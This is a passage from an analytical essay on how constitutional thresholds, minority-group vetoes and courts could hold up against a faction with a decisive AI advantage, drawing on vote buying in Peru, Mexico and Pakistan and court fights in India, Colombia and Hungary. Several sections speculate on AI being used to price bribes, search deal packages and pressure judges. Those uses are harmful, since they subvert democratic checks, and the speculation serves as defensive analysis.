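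Opponents can defend themselves if they can hold one another to an agreement. Talking alone doesn't help in Dal Bó's model, although it helped the students in Cason and Mui's experiments. A party that can punish defectors raises the price of buying votes. So does a secret ballot when members care mostly about the outcome, because the buyer can no longer tell whose vote was decisive. But a secret ballot prevents voters from punishing a member who sold their vote.

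The threshold matters again if some members refuse every offer. With 66 such members in a parliament of 200, an amendment that requires a two-thirds majority needs the votes of all the other 134, so each of them is decisive and can demand full compensation. With 67, the amendment fails. Under a three-quarters rule, 51 such members would be enough to block it.

A buyer can get part of the same effect by convincing people that the others have already sold their votes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the jury-tampering case against the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa. According to a witness, Hoffa tried to persuade jurors that he already controlled the rest of the jury. A juror who believes this expects that refusing will change nothing, and so may accept a small bribe.

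It is harder to establish whether legislators' votes are this cheap. Americans give surprisingly little money to politicians, considering how much policy is worth to the donors. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue that most contributions are a way of taking part in politics and do not buy policy. If so, a richer faction couldn't simply buy more votes through campaign contributions. A more worrying explanation, from Dal Bó's model, is that buyers pay little because each member has so little control over the result. In that case, a faction might need hardly any extra wealth to buy the votes.

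### The receipts in Peru

Direct evidence on the price of votes is rare because buyers and sellers usually hide the payments. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori, kept signed receipts and filmed many of his payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid different people between 1998 and 2000.

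| Who received the money | Approximate monthly total |
| --- | --- |
| Opposition legislators | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $250,000 (a rough estimate) |
| Television channels | Over $3 million |

In 2000 Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. Most received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, compared with about $9,000 a month in official pay and expenses.

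Montesinos was buying a bare majority. Two-thirds of the Congress would have been 80 votes, 29 more than Fujimori had. To keep the same margin of two, Montesinos would have needed 31 members, who would have cost roughly $550,000 a month at the average price he paid. Members bought later would probably have wanted more. Even at twice the price, the bill would have been well below what he paid for television. His bookkeeper said that $8 million to $9 million a month was coming in by 2000.

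Television cost so much more because he needed all the large channels. If one legislator asked for too much, he could try another, but a single independent channel could expose him. McMillan and Zoido add that television lets citizens know that everyone else has seen the same wrongdoing, which helps them resist together, as they must in Weingast's game. The channel owners were also richer than judges or legislators, so the price difference doesn't reflect only political importance.

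Montesinos left out one cable channel that had only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 it repeatedly showed a video of him paying an opposition legislator, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Other channels followed, and this one failure of secrecy was enough to bring down Fujimori's government. Montesinos had bought the legislators cheaply, but keeping the purchases secret was expensive.

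### The last votes in Mexico and Pakistan

The seat formula gave Mexico's governing coalition its two-thirds in the lower house in 2024, but the coalition was slightly short in the Senate. It won over two senators from a small opposition party, which brought it to 85 of the 86 votes it needed, according to Aztec Reports' *Mexico’s MORENA party passes controversial judicial reform*. On the night of 10 September the Senate debated an amendment to have voters elect all federal judges.

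The missing vote came from Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez, a senator from the conservative opposition party PAN. Mexico News Daily's *Senate approves AMLO’s judicial reform to overhaul Mexico’s judiciary* reports that several sources suspected a deal to drop criminal charges against him, his father and his brother. Yunes said he decided after evaluating the plan, according to The Spokesman-Review. PAN's Senate leader told reporters that opposition members had complained of bribes and blackmail, according to CNN (2024).

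The amendment passed by 86 votes to 41. Another opposition senator was absent amid allegations that somebody had detained him to stop him voting, although Morena, the largest governing party, denied any wrongdoing (Stabroek News' *Mexican Senate approves judicial overhaul in victory for Lopez Obrador* (2024)). Mexico requires two-thirds of the members present. With all 128 senators present, the coalition needed 86 votes, but with 127 it needed 85, which it had without the switch, so either the switch or the absence would have been enough by itself.

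Pakistan's government won two-thirds majorities for constitutional amendments twice in thirteen months, each time needing 64 of 96 senators and 224 of 336 members of the National Assembly. In October 2024 it spent weeks negotiating with the religious party JUI-F, whose leader, Fazlur Rehman, obtained changes to the court reforms and a commitment to end interest-based banking by 2028. Two senators from a Baloch party voted for the amendment against their party's orders. The party's leader said they had been coerced, which the government denied. In the National Assembly, a few members elected with the support of the opposition party PTI also voted yes.

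In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that parliament must not count votes that members cast against their party's instructions on such matters, so buying those votes would have been useless. The court reversed the ruling 17 days before the Senate voted in 2024. A rule against counting defectors' votes can therefore protect a constitution from bribery, but it also gives party leaders control over every member's vote.

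For the second amendment, in November 2025, the government no longer needed JUI-F's votes in the National Assembly. That June, a Supreme Court bench created under the first amendment had overturned an earlier decision giving PTI a share of the seats reserved for women and religious minorities, and most of those seats went to the governing parties. In the Senate, two opposition members voted for the amendment, which passed with exactly the 64 votes it needed.

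| Vote | Votes needed | Votes obtained | To spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peru's Congress, 2000 (bare majority) | 61 | 63 | 2 |
| Mexico's Senate, 2024 | 85 | 86 | 1 |
| Pakistan's Senate, 2024 | 64 | 65 | 1 |
| Pakistan's National Assembly, 2024 | 224 | 225 | 1 |
| Pakistan's Senate, 2025 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

None of these governments bought the large surplus of votes that is cheapest in Groseclose and Snyder's simplest case. Their opponents may have had nothing to offer a wavering member, or too little time to offer it. In either case, *W* was close to zero and a narrow majority was the cheapest. These governments could also make offers that an opposition can't match, such as rewriting a bill or, where prosecutors answer to the government, perhaps dropping a case.

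### What AI companies' money can buy

A faction that owned the leading AI companies might be far richer than any opposition party. The most familiar way to use such money is to spend it on elections, as the AI industry did in the 2026 American midterms. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Groups that wanted stricter AI rules also had money, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to one of them. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly in November, while groups favouring AI safety did well.

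That result suggests that campaign money buys little when voters dislike its source and the other side can reply. It is weaker evidence about buying members who already hold seats, because changing an election's result means persuading thousands of people, while the invented party needed only 14.

Investment may be more useful than donations, because a company can announce a data centre openly and the member can defend it to voters. One project might also influence several members. If 20 districts want a data centre and the company will build only one, all 20 members have a reason to please the company before it decides. But some communities don't want data centres, and the offer could lose a member votes there.

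Threats could be cheaper still because, unlike a promise, a threat costs money only when it fails. A company whose AI ran a state's hospitals could hint to legislators that it would raise prices or slow service unless they gave way. A government that lived on revenue from AI instead of taxes could make such threats more freely. No AI company is known to have used such threats to influence a vote on a constitutional amendment.

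### Finding deals and exposing them

AI could also help a faction buy the same votes for less money. Suppose one of the 80 opponents would support the amendment for 1 unit of money, another for 2, and so on up to 80, but the faction doesn't know who wants what. If it makes everyone the same offer, it has to offer 14 units to get 14 votes, for a total of 196. If it knows each member's price, it can pay the cheapest 14 exactly what they want, for a total of 105. An AI that accurately estimated these prices from speeches, debts and local polls would save the faction almost half its money.

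Most political deals involve concessions that please one member and annoy another. Just 30 possible concessions can be combined into more than a billion packages, and human negotiators try only a few, often in an order that depends on who will speak to whom. A faction whose AI searched far more packages might still fail to win the votes because members lie about what they want or don't trust the faction to keep its promises.

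Dal Bó doubts that a buyer could quickly and safely explain a promise that depends on everyone else's vote. AI agents negotiating for each member could handle such terms easily. They could serve the opposition just as well, for example by managing a pact in which each of 67 members would lose something valuable by defecting. To buy a member's vote, the faction would then also have to compensate the member for that loss.

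Running a secret network also takes a lot of work. Montesinos had people transcribing the television news around the clock to check that the station owners were keeping their promises, and his network involved more than 1,400 people, any of whom could have talked. If AI did the monitoring and bookkeeping, a faction would need fewer accomplices, though the members whose votes it bought would still know.

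The same tools could help journalists and opposition parties uncover a deal. An AI could compare every late change of position with public contracts, dropped prosecutions, property records and new jobs for relatives. A hundred small newsrooms with good AI could each do what Peru's cable channel did. Silence would then cost the faction more, because it would have to buy or block every group able to run the search.

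Video evidence might persuade fewer people now than it did in 2000. Kouri said on television that the $15,000 was a loan, and hardly anyone believed him. A legislator in the same position today could say that AI generated the video. Investigators would then also need bank records or a witness, and the faction would only have to delay them until the vote.

Exposure is least effective against deals that are already public, like those in the invented parliament. An opposition AI could add up what each member had received, but the members could reply that they had got a good deal for their districts.

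## Whether minority-group vetoes can stop a dominant faction

In the invented parliament of 200, the faction could take its last 14 votes from whichever opponents wanted least in return. A constitution can remove that choice by requiring the approval of each of several named groups, which is called a *concurrent majority*. Suppose a language minority makes up 30 percent of a country's voters. If 95 percent of the majority and 45 percent of the minority vote for an amendment, it has the support of 80 percent of all voters but fails because most of the minority did not approve it.

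### Calhoun's argument and whom it served

John C. Calhoun, an American vice president and later a senator for South Carolina, made the classic case for minority-group vetoes in his *Disquisition on Government* (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Union and Liberty*). According to Rice (1991), Calhoun reasoned that voters don't all have the same interests, so "self-government" in practice means that the larger part governs the smaller, and that the larger part will abuse this power as surely as a king would. He thought written constitutions, separate branches of government and a free press help but aren't enough, and concluded that each major interest needs its own veto.

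Calhoun wrote this in defence of slavery. The minority he wanted to protect was the slaveholding South, and he himself enslaved people and called slavery "a positive good" in the Senate. The *Disquisition* appeared in 1851, after his death, and *Calhoun versus Madison* describes how it strengthened the conviction of Southern leaders in the decade before the Civil War. In practice, a group veto belongs to whoever is allowed to speak for the group. Enslaved people were more than half of South Carolina's population, but they would have had no part in giving or refusing the South's consent.

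### Four rules in use

| | Groups that must consent | Votes needed | What the rule covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Ireland | Unionists and nationalists | 60% overall and 40% of each group, or a majority overall and of each group | A few fixed matters, and any vote on which 30 of 90 members sign a petition |
| Belgium | Dutch and French speakers | Two-thirds overall and a majority of each group, in each house | Special laws, such as those moving language boundaries |
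| Bosnia | Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs | A majority of each group's delegates in the upper house | Any proposal that three of a group's five delegates declare harmful to its vital interests |
| North Macedonia | Members from minority communities, counted together | Two-thirds overall and a majority of these members | Constitutional amendments on listed subjects |

Northern Ireland's veto, the *petition of concern*, dates from the 1998 peace agreement between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. It can defeat a measure that most Assembly members support (Deb 2021, *Judicialising the legislative process*). Members submitted seven petitions before 2003 and 118 between 2011 and 2016 (McCulloch 2017, *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*). Many of the later petitions targeted separate clauses of the same bill.

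The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) was then the only party with 30 seats. It tabled 82 petitions of concern alone (The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*). One blocked same-sex marriage in 2015 after members voted for it 53 to 52. Since 2022 a petition has needed signatures from at least two parties. In June 2026 unionists used one to stop a plan to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14. They needed four signatures from the Ulster Unionist Party, and four of its eight members signed (Slugger O'Toole's *One Bill, Three Stories, Zero Changes* (2026)).

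**Belgium** requires majorities in both its Dutch- and French-speaking groups to pass special laws (Constitute's translation, *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*), but not to amend the constitution. Amendments need two-thirds of each house, and the rule, as quoted by Behrendt, doesn't mention language groups. In the lower house, with roughly 90 Dutch speakers and 60 French speakers, a united Dutch-speaking group would need about ten French speakers to amend the constitution but 31 to pass a special law. Agreement between the groups can take a long time. Belgium went 541 days without a new government in 2010 and 2011 while parties from both groups negotiated. Eight parties then backed a package of special laws and amendments that gave the regions more power.

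**Bosnia's** veto is the easiest of the four to invoke, since three people can do it. If members of another group object, a commission has five days to find a compromise, and the case then goes to the Constitutional Court (Parliamentary Assembly of BiH). By 2013 the court had decided nine such disputes and upheld the veto claim in four (McCulloch). That year Bosniak delegates blocked a law on identity numbers because they objected to the hurried procedure. They did so although parents could not get numbers for newborn children and crowds were protesting in the capital (BiH Dayton Project). The court ruled that the veto did not meet the procedural requirements (Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina).

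**North Macedonia** is the only one of the four where the rule has recently come up in a dispute over amending the constitution. In 2022 its government agreed to name Bulgarians in the preamble, because Bulgaria would otherwise keep blocking its talks on joining the European Union. OSW's *Waiting for Godot* (2026) explains that the government could not get the votes of two-thirds of parliament. The Albanian parties, with about a quarter of the seats, were willing to vote for the change, so the minority veto probably would not have blocked the amendment even if it had met the ordinary two-thirds threshold.

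The current prime minister, Hristijan Mickoski, leads VMRO-DPMNE, which opposed the 2022 deal and has enough seats to block it. In September 2026 Mickoski offered to pass the amendment if it took effect only after every EU member had ratified North Macedonia's accession (DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026)). In November he said the government's position had not changed (Republika English's *Mickoski* (2026)). One reason for caution is that repeal would need the same double majority. European Western Balkans' *Resolving the deadlock* (2026) argues that the amendment would in practice be permanent, even if Bulgaria made new demands.

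### What the veto does to each channel

None of these countries has faced a faction with a decisive AI advantage, so what follows is conjecture. Suppose 36 of the 80 opponents in the invented parliament represent a language minority, and none of the faction's 120 members does. With a minority veto, an amendment needs 134 votes in total, including 19 from those 36 members.

| Faction's own seats | Opponents needed under the two-thirds rule | Opponents needed with the group veto as well |
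| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 14 of 80 | 19, all from the minority |
| 134 | 0 | 19, all from the minority |
| 150 | 0 | 19, all from the minority |

If a faction is just short of two-thirds, the veto raises the number of opponents it must win over by only five, though the votes of the 44 opponents outside the minority can no longer help it. The veto adds much more against a faction that has won a landslide. Persuading the majority population could take the faction from 120 seats to 150, but it would still need 19 votes from the minority.

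A minority-group veto lets the faction concentrate its efforts on a few dozen legislators and the voters who elect them. If the country casts five million votes and the minority casts 900,000 of them, a party would need about 475,000 votes to win 19 of the minority's 36 seats, a majority, under proportional representation. That is less than a tenth of the national vote. Outsiders used to find it harder to campaign in a minority language because they had to find people who spoke it well. AI that writes and speaks the language fluently removes that obstacle, and there may be only two or three newspapers or broadcasters in the language to respond to the faction's campaign.

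*Economic leverage* might also become easier to use, because minorities often live close together and one employer or hospital contract can affect most of their legislators at once. *Coalition coordination* has an obvious starting point, since the faction already knows that the group cares about its schools and language. The members could ask for a great deal because their votes would be decisive. Still, only 18 of the 36 need to refuse to block the amendment, and 18 people who know one another may find it easier to stay united than 67 people from several parties.

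### Winning the group from inside

A faction doesn't have to win over 19 legislators individually if one party leader controls them. In North Macedonia, the Albanian party DUI governed with VMRO-DPMNE from 2008 to 2016, under Prime Minister Nikola Gruevski. By the end of that period, the European Commission said the country suffered from state capture. The minority veto hadn't prevented this, partly because it covered only subjects such as language, education and local government, and partly because DUI, the largest party entitled to use it, was in the cabinet.

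A similar approach could work on Bosnia's five Serb delegates. The parliament of the Serb-majority region chooses them, so whoever controls that parliament can control the whole group's veto.

The faction could also *sponsor a friendly party* by paying for a new minority party that agrees with it about the amendment and sounds more devoted to the group than the existing parties do. Voters from outside the group could help elect it, if the rules let them. Željko Komšić has won the Croat seat on Bosnia's three-member presidency four times, and Croat nationalist parties complain that Bosniak voters put him there. Komšić campaigns as a representative of all citizens, and no hidden faction was behind his victories, but they show that a larger group can decide who represents a smaller one.

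The easiest way around a minority-group veto may be to change who counts as a member of the group. Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly choose their own designation, and Daniel Holder, a human rights advocate, told a parliamentary committee that it isn't linked to any indicator of community background (Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021)). In November 2001 David Trimble failed to become First Minister because too few unionists voted for him. Four days later three members of the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, registered as unionists, and Trimble won. Later rules stopped members from switching designation mid-term unless they change party.

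If members can freely declare their language group, 37 of the faction's 120 members could register in the language minority and outvote the original 36. A test of ancestry or mother tongue would stop them, but it would also shut out people of mixed background and require an official to decide who qualifies.

A faction that can influence which voting rule applies may not need to change the membership. In June 2026 a committee of North Macedonia's parliament decided that a law on ethnic representation in public jobs needed a majority of the members present, instead of a majority of all members (Republika English's *Parliament sets rules for the vote on the ethnic representation law* (2026)).

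### Objections and replies

Critics say group vetoes freeze identities by rewarding politicians who defend their own group most loudly and by leaving people who reject the official labels unprotected. Komšić's office has asked Bosnia's Constitutional Court to strike down the vital-interest rules because they exclude everyone who is not Bosniak, Croat or Serb (Avaz's *Komšić urges Constitutional Court that provisions on vital interest be declared unconstitutional*). McCulloch replies that a veto need not be reserved for named groups. Any 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly can sign a petition of concern, and at least four petitions had both unionist and nationalist signatures. This is a good reply for ordinary politics, but the more freely people can enter a group, the more easily a faction can infiltrate it.

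People worry more about deadlock. Calhoun's answer was that juries must agree unanimously and usually do, because jurors can't go home until they have. The political scientist Arend Lijphart expected groups to use vetoes sparingly for fear of retaliation. In practice, there has been less deadlock than the objection suggests. Alex Schwartz, a law lecturer quoted by The Detail, found that Northern Ireland's Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. Belgium's "alarm bell", which lets three-quarters of a language group suspend a bill, had been used only twice by 2017.

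Blocking constitutional amendments also does less damage than blocking budgets, because the government can carry on without new amendments. But a group veto, like a high threshold, can block repairs to the constitution. A party inside the minority that is friendly to the faction could protect the faction's clauses even from a later government with 160 of the 200 seats.

The third complaint is that parties use vetoes for their own gain. McCulloch sorted Northern Irish petitions from 2011 to 2016 by topic and judged that about 70 percent concerned a community's vital interests, 12 percent concerned equality issues such as marriage, and 18 percent were questionable. According to the commissioner who investigates complaints against members, five members had been found guilty of misconduct since 2012, and petitions saved three of them from punishment.

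An independent check on each veto could reduce such abuse. The 1998 agreement provided for a committee to examine whether the measure threatened equality or human rights, but by January 2023 no petition had led to the committee being convened (CAJ (2023)). Bosnia's court does check vetoes, so a faction could defeat one by winning over the judges.

In a statistical comparison of democracies since 1975, Graham, Miller and Strøm found that guarantees of inclusion, such as mutual vetoes and reserved seats, helped democracy survive mainly in countries that had recently been through civil conflict. Limits on what leaders can do, such as independent courts, helped in other countries as well. That is a reason to doubt that a peaceful country would gain much by giving vetoes to ethnic groups. However, countries don't adopt these rules at random, and the study could not cover a faction with a decisive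 AI advantage, since none has appeared yet.

### Who would need a veto

The people with the most to fear from a faction with a decisive AI advantage could be workers who have lost their jobs to AI and live on state payments, or residents of towns whose hospitals run on the faction's software. They could also be the customers and staff of a rival AI company, or everyone who votes for the opposition. The faction might have no conflict with any ethnic group or region.

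Most of these groups would be hard to define in a constitution. Displaced workers might be a tenth of the population one year and half of it a few years later, and the government would probably keep the register of who counted as displaced. These groups would also struggle to obtain a veto. The vetoes in Northern Ireland, Bosnia and North Macedonia came out of armed conflicts, in which each side could threaten to go on fighting. People whose labour nobody needs have much less leverage.

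Opposition parties are easier to identify. A constitution could require an amendment to win the votes of most members outside the governing party. In the invented parliament, the faction would then need votes from 41 of its 80 opponents instead of 14. If it won 150 seats, it would still need votes from 26 of the other 50 members.

The faction could get around this by splitting in two before the election. If 54 of its 120 members sat as a nominally separate party, 134 members would count as outside the government, and an amendment would need 68 of them. The faction would already have 54 of those votes and would again need 14 more. In most countries, a court would have to decide whether the new party was a real one.

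## Whether courts can strike down an amendment that met the threshold

An amendment abolishing elections would be void in Germany even if the faction in the invented parliament won all 200 votes for it. Some constitutions, including Germany's, contain *unamendable provisions*, which no majority may lawfully change. In other countries, judges have inferred similar limits that the text doesn't state. Both kinds of limit depend on judges willing to enforce them and a government that obeys the judges.

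### A power to amend is not a power to destroy

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law bars amendments that affect the division of the country into Länder, their part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court has never annulled an amendment under this clause. In 1970 three of its eight judges wanted to annul one that let the state tap telephones without court review, but the other five upheld it. Nobody knows whether the clause would stop a government determined to break it.

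India's constitution doesn't list any unamendable provisions. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that Parliament may amend any article but may not alter the constitution's *basic structure*. The judges didn't fully agree on what that structure included, and later cases have added to it. Within days of the ruling, Indira Gandhi's government passed over three judges from the majority and made one of the dissenters chief justice.

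The doctrine survived her. In 1975 the court annulled part of an amendment that had put her own disputed election beyond the reach of judges, although it upheld the election on other grounds. A 1976 amendment then barred courts from questioning any amendment at all. The court annulled that too, in 1980, reasoning that Parliament could not use a limited power to make the same power unlimited. (The court was less brave about people than about its own jurisdiction. In 1976 it accepted that the government could detain opponents without letting them challenge their detention.)

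The Israeli legal scholar Yaniv Roznai gives the fullest defence of court rulings that strike down amendments in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He distinguishes the people's power to found a constitution from the power to amend it, which the constitution delegates to a legislature. Like a trustee who may repair a house but not demolish it, the legislature faces some limits even where the constitution lists none. Roznai also thinks judges should defer more when the amendment procedure resembles a founding, with wide participation and several approvals. By that standard, judges should scrutinise most closely amendments like Hungary's, which a single chamber can pass in one vote.

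Under Roznai's theory, the people may still replace the whole constitution. A faction with a decisive AI advantage that could persuade most voters might ask them to do so in a referendum, instead of seeking an amendment. The theory would then give judges little ground to object, unless they doubted that the vote expressed what the people wanted.

### A president who accepted the answer

Colombia's Constitutional Court used this doctrine to stop a popular president, Álvaro Uribe. In 2005 it had upheld an amendment allowing his re-election. In 2009 Congress called a referendum on letting him run for a third term, and the court blocked it in February 2010 by seven votes to two.

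Colombia's judges blocked the referendum on a third presidential term partly on procedural grounds. The campaign collecting signatures had spent far more than the law allowed, and Congress had changed the question people had signed for. The judges also held that a third term would replace the constitution instead of amending it. Colombia staggers the terms of judges, central bankers and oversight officials so that one president chooses only some of them, but a president with twelve years in office could influence nearly all those appointments.

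Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August. The judges had examined how the promoters got their support, which a vote count doesn't show. A court with the same powers could examine whether a faction broke spending or data-protection rules while using AI to gather votes, but it would find nothing wrong with a campaign that was merely more effective than its rivals'.

Uribe also did not control the court. Only three of the nine judges came from lists the president had drawn up, and at least one of those three voted against the referendum.

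### Judges who removed the limits

Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, scholars of comparative constitutional law, use the term *abusive judicial review* for rulings in which judges knowingly undermine the core of electoral democracy. In the weaker form, judges approve what a government has done. In the stronger form, they remove a democratic safeguard themselves.

| Ruling | What the judges removed | How the president's side had gained influence over them |
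| --- | --- | --- |
| Honduras, 2015 | A ban on presidential re-election that the constitution made unamendable | Congress had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges in 2012 |
| Bolivia, 2017 | A limit on consecutive terms, which voters had refused to relax in 2016 | The governing party's two-thirds majority had chosen the candidates in judicial elections |
| El Salvador, 2021 | A ban on consecutive presidential terms | A new legislature had dismissed all five judges on its first day |

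The Honduran case is the strongest evidence against relying on unamendable provisions. No majority could lawfully change the ban on presidential re-election, but the judges declared it inapplicable because, they said, it conflicted with other rights. In Bolivia, judges set aside term limits by citing the right to take part in politics under the American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that many Latin American countries had joined partly to guard against dictatorship. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that the treaty gives no right to indefinite re-election, and Bolivia's tribunal later abandoned its earlier interpretation.

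A clause that no parliament can amend may encourage a faction to capture the court, because that is the only route left that looks lawful. The Salvadoran judges issued their ruling four months after the legislature appointed them, which is faster than most amendment procedures and required no further vote outside the court.

### Taking amendments away from the judges

A faction with enough votes can also end judicial review of amendments by passing another amendment. Mexico's governing coalition did this in October 2024, while the Supreme Court was considering challenges to an earlier amendment on electing judges. The new text bars every challenge to a constitutional amendment, including those already before the courts. India's Supreme Court struck down a very similar clause in 1980.

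On 5 November 2024, Mexico's Supreme Court considered a proposal to annul parts of the judicial amendment. Annulment required eight of the eleven votes. Three judges sided with the government, as expected, and a fourth, Alberto Pérez Dayán, also declined to support the proposal, so it failed with seven votes. The following June, Mexicans elected nine judges to replace the entire court, with turnout of about 13 percent.

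Under a clause added in 1985, no court may question an amendment to Pakistan's constitution, but a majority of the Supreme Court's judges held in 2015 that some limits on amendments still applied. The 27th Amendment, of November 2025, moved constitutional cases to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The president appointed its first chief justice on the prime minister's advice, and two senior Supreme Court judges resigned in protest. A government that can choose which judges hear constitutional cases can weaken judicial review of amendments without changing the law those judges apply.

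### Hungary's limit changes sides

Hungary's Constitutional Court once came close to developing a doctrine like India's. Fidesz had passed "transitional provisions" separately from the constitution but declared them part of it. In 2012 the court examined what kind of rules they were and annulled some of them. Tímea Drinóczi calls this creative resistance in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026). Fidesz responded in March 2013 with an amendment that put many of the same provisions into the constitution's text and let the court review amendments only for procedural faults. The court accepted the new limit two months later.

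In July 2026 Fidesz, now in opposition, sought the kind of review it had abolished, and its members filed four petitions against parts of the new majority's 16th and 17th amendments. The first had 51 valid signatures, one more than the quarter of parliament that such a petition needs. The members could not challenge the amendments' content directly, so they argued that a rule aimed at one identifiable person or a few existing institutions is not a constitutional rule, however many members vote for it. Verfassungsblog notes that the petitions also distinguished the power to amend a constitution from the power to found one. This is Roznai's distinction, which Fidesz had ignored in government.

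The judges rejected the first petition on 13 August and the other three on 17 August. In the first order (Alkotmánybíróság, 2026), the majority held that a fault is procedural if parliament could cure it by passing the same text again with the correct procedure. If the text itself would have to change, the objection is to its substance, which the court may not review. Fidesz didn't dispute that parliament had followed the procedure. It had also challenged only one article, whereas a procedural fault would have invalidated the whole amendment.

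Five of the fifteen judges dissented in the case about the president's removal, according to *Mindegyik Fidesz-beadványt elutasította az Alkotmánybíróság, Baka András elfoglalhatja Magyarország köztársasági elnöki székét* (Zoltai, 2026). The majority added that Hungary has no unamendable provisions against which to measure an amendment.

Péter Polt, the court's president, had set out the main counterargument in his dissent from the first order. He argued that a rule against reviewing amendments applies only to amendments, so judges must first decide whether a text is one. Otherwise parliament could put any text beyond review by calling it an amendment. Tünde Handó, another dissenter, compared this to checking whether a claimant has filled in the required parts of a form, which a court can do without deciding who is right.

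Polt has found a real gap, because under the majority's reading parliament could put a prison sentence for one named opponent into the constitution. But any test for what counts as a genuine amendment would require judges to examine its content, which the 2013 rule was meant to prevent. Polt also had a personal stake, because he and two other dissenters in the president's case were among the four judges whose terms the 17th Amendment was about to end.

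Several judges in the majority disliked the amendments too. András Patyi wrote that he doubted some of them as a scholar but had no power to review them as a judge, and Ildikó Marosi considered constitutional culture the real limit on a two-thirds majority. The constitutional lawyer László Majtényi said in Népszava's *Meglepetésre nem okozott meglepetést az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) that it seemed to suit most of the judges that Fidesz had relieved them of the chance to decide.

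Judges on Hungary's constitutional court had already avoided a decision in June, when President Sulyok asked the court to protect him from removal. Seven judges withdrew from the case, leaving eight, and the full court needs ten to rule, as bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian president suffers major setback as constitutional court sidelines petition* reported.

A stronger court might have stopped Fidesz from entrenching itself in 2013. But by 2026 Fidesz had chosen most of the judges, and a stronger court might have kept its other appointees in office against a majority that had won 70 percent of the seats. Judicial review of amendments can block attempts to undo entrenchment, just as a high threshold can, and it can do so for longer if the judges outlast the government that chose them.

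### How long it takes to win a court

How much a court can resist depends on how soon the faction can replace its judges. Suppose judges serve terms of *T* years and their seats fall vacant at even intervals. A faction that can fill *f* of the seats and needs *m* for a majority will have one after about *mT*/*f* years. If *f* is smaller than *m*, it never will.

| Court | What the faction must control | Seats it can fill | Years to a majority |
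| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary, 12-year terms (until 2026) | Two-thirds of parliament | 15 of 15 | 6.4 |
| Hungary, 9-year terms (since 2026) | Two-thirds of parliament | 15 of 15 | 4.8 |
| Germany, one panel of eight judges | Two-thirds of both houses | 8 of 8 | 7.5 |
| Italy | The presidency and three-fifths of parliament | 10 of 15 | 7.2 |
| Colombia | The president's lists of candidates | 3 of 9 | Never |

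Italy's higher courts choose five of the Constitutional Court's judges. In Colombia, the Senate elects every Constitutional Court judge, but two other courts draw up six of the nine lists of candidates. A faction would have to find friendly candidates on those six lists or influence the courts that write them.

These times assume that the faction leaves the rules alone, and Hungary's recent experience shows how much difference changing them makes. ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reports that a new retirement age removed four judges on 1 September, a fifth had already left under other new rules, and the deputy president's 12-year term was due to end in November. Parliament elected one replacement in July and five in September, each of the five by 137 votes to 6. All six were Tisza's nominees. Sereg's *Alkotmánybíró-választások után* (2026) reports that the opposition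 got no share of the seats.

Tisza needs eight judges for a majority. Four more seats open in 2028, when the terms of judges elected by parliament in 2016 end. Tisza could then have chosen ten of the fifteen judges, less than three years after winning power. Under the old rules, only the deputy president's seat would have fallen vacant in 2026, and Tisza would have chosen five judges by the end of 2028. The shorter terms didn't speed this up, because sitting judges kept their 12-year terms, but they will let whoever next wins a two-thirds majority replace judges sooner.

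Tisza's judges will not necessarily obey Tisza. One of them, Nóra Chronowski, told parliament she would see the annulment of a law as a sign that the constitutional transition had succeeded. But a faction with worse intentions could have filled the same ten seats under the same rules. Where two-thirds of one chamber can both amend the constitution and choose the judges, the court protects the constitution only until enough of the old judges have been replaced.

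Fazekas and colleagues wanted parliament to give the opposition a real part in choosing judges, with a safeguard against the opposition using that role to stall appointments. Germany has such a safeguard, which lets one house fill a seat if the other fails to do so in time.

### What AI could add

No court has yet faced a faction with a decisive AI advantage. The advantage might help the faction most immediately in drafting amendments. An AI that had read every relevant judgment could test thousands of versions of an amendment against the judges' past reasoning and find the one most likely to survive. It could also split a plan into twenty amendments, none of which looks like an attack on the basic structure. The Colombian judges handled a similar problem by considering how a third term would affect all the other appointments, but they could see the plan in a single proposal. Judges with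 good AI of their own could trace how twenty amendments would work together, though they would need to get that AI from a supplier the faction didn't control.

The faction could also pressure the judges. In the invented parliament it had to win over 14 opponents, but a court may have only one or two members who are open to persuasion, and their signed opinions help identify them. AI could search a judge's finances and family connections, or run a nonstop campaign of abuse. Most of this is already possible with enough staff.

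A court's voting rule determines how many judges a faction must sway to stop it from annulling an amendment. In Mexico, annulment required eight of eleven votes, and eight judges seemed ready to annul, so the faction needed to sway only one of them. If it had a 20 percent chance of swaying each judge, independently, its chance of success would have been 83 percent. If six votes had been enough to annul, the faction would have needed to sway three of the eight, and its chance would have fallen to 20 percent. High quorums carry a similar risk. In Hungary, six judges can prevent a ruling by staying away.

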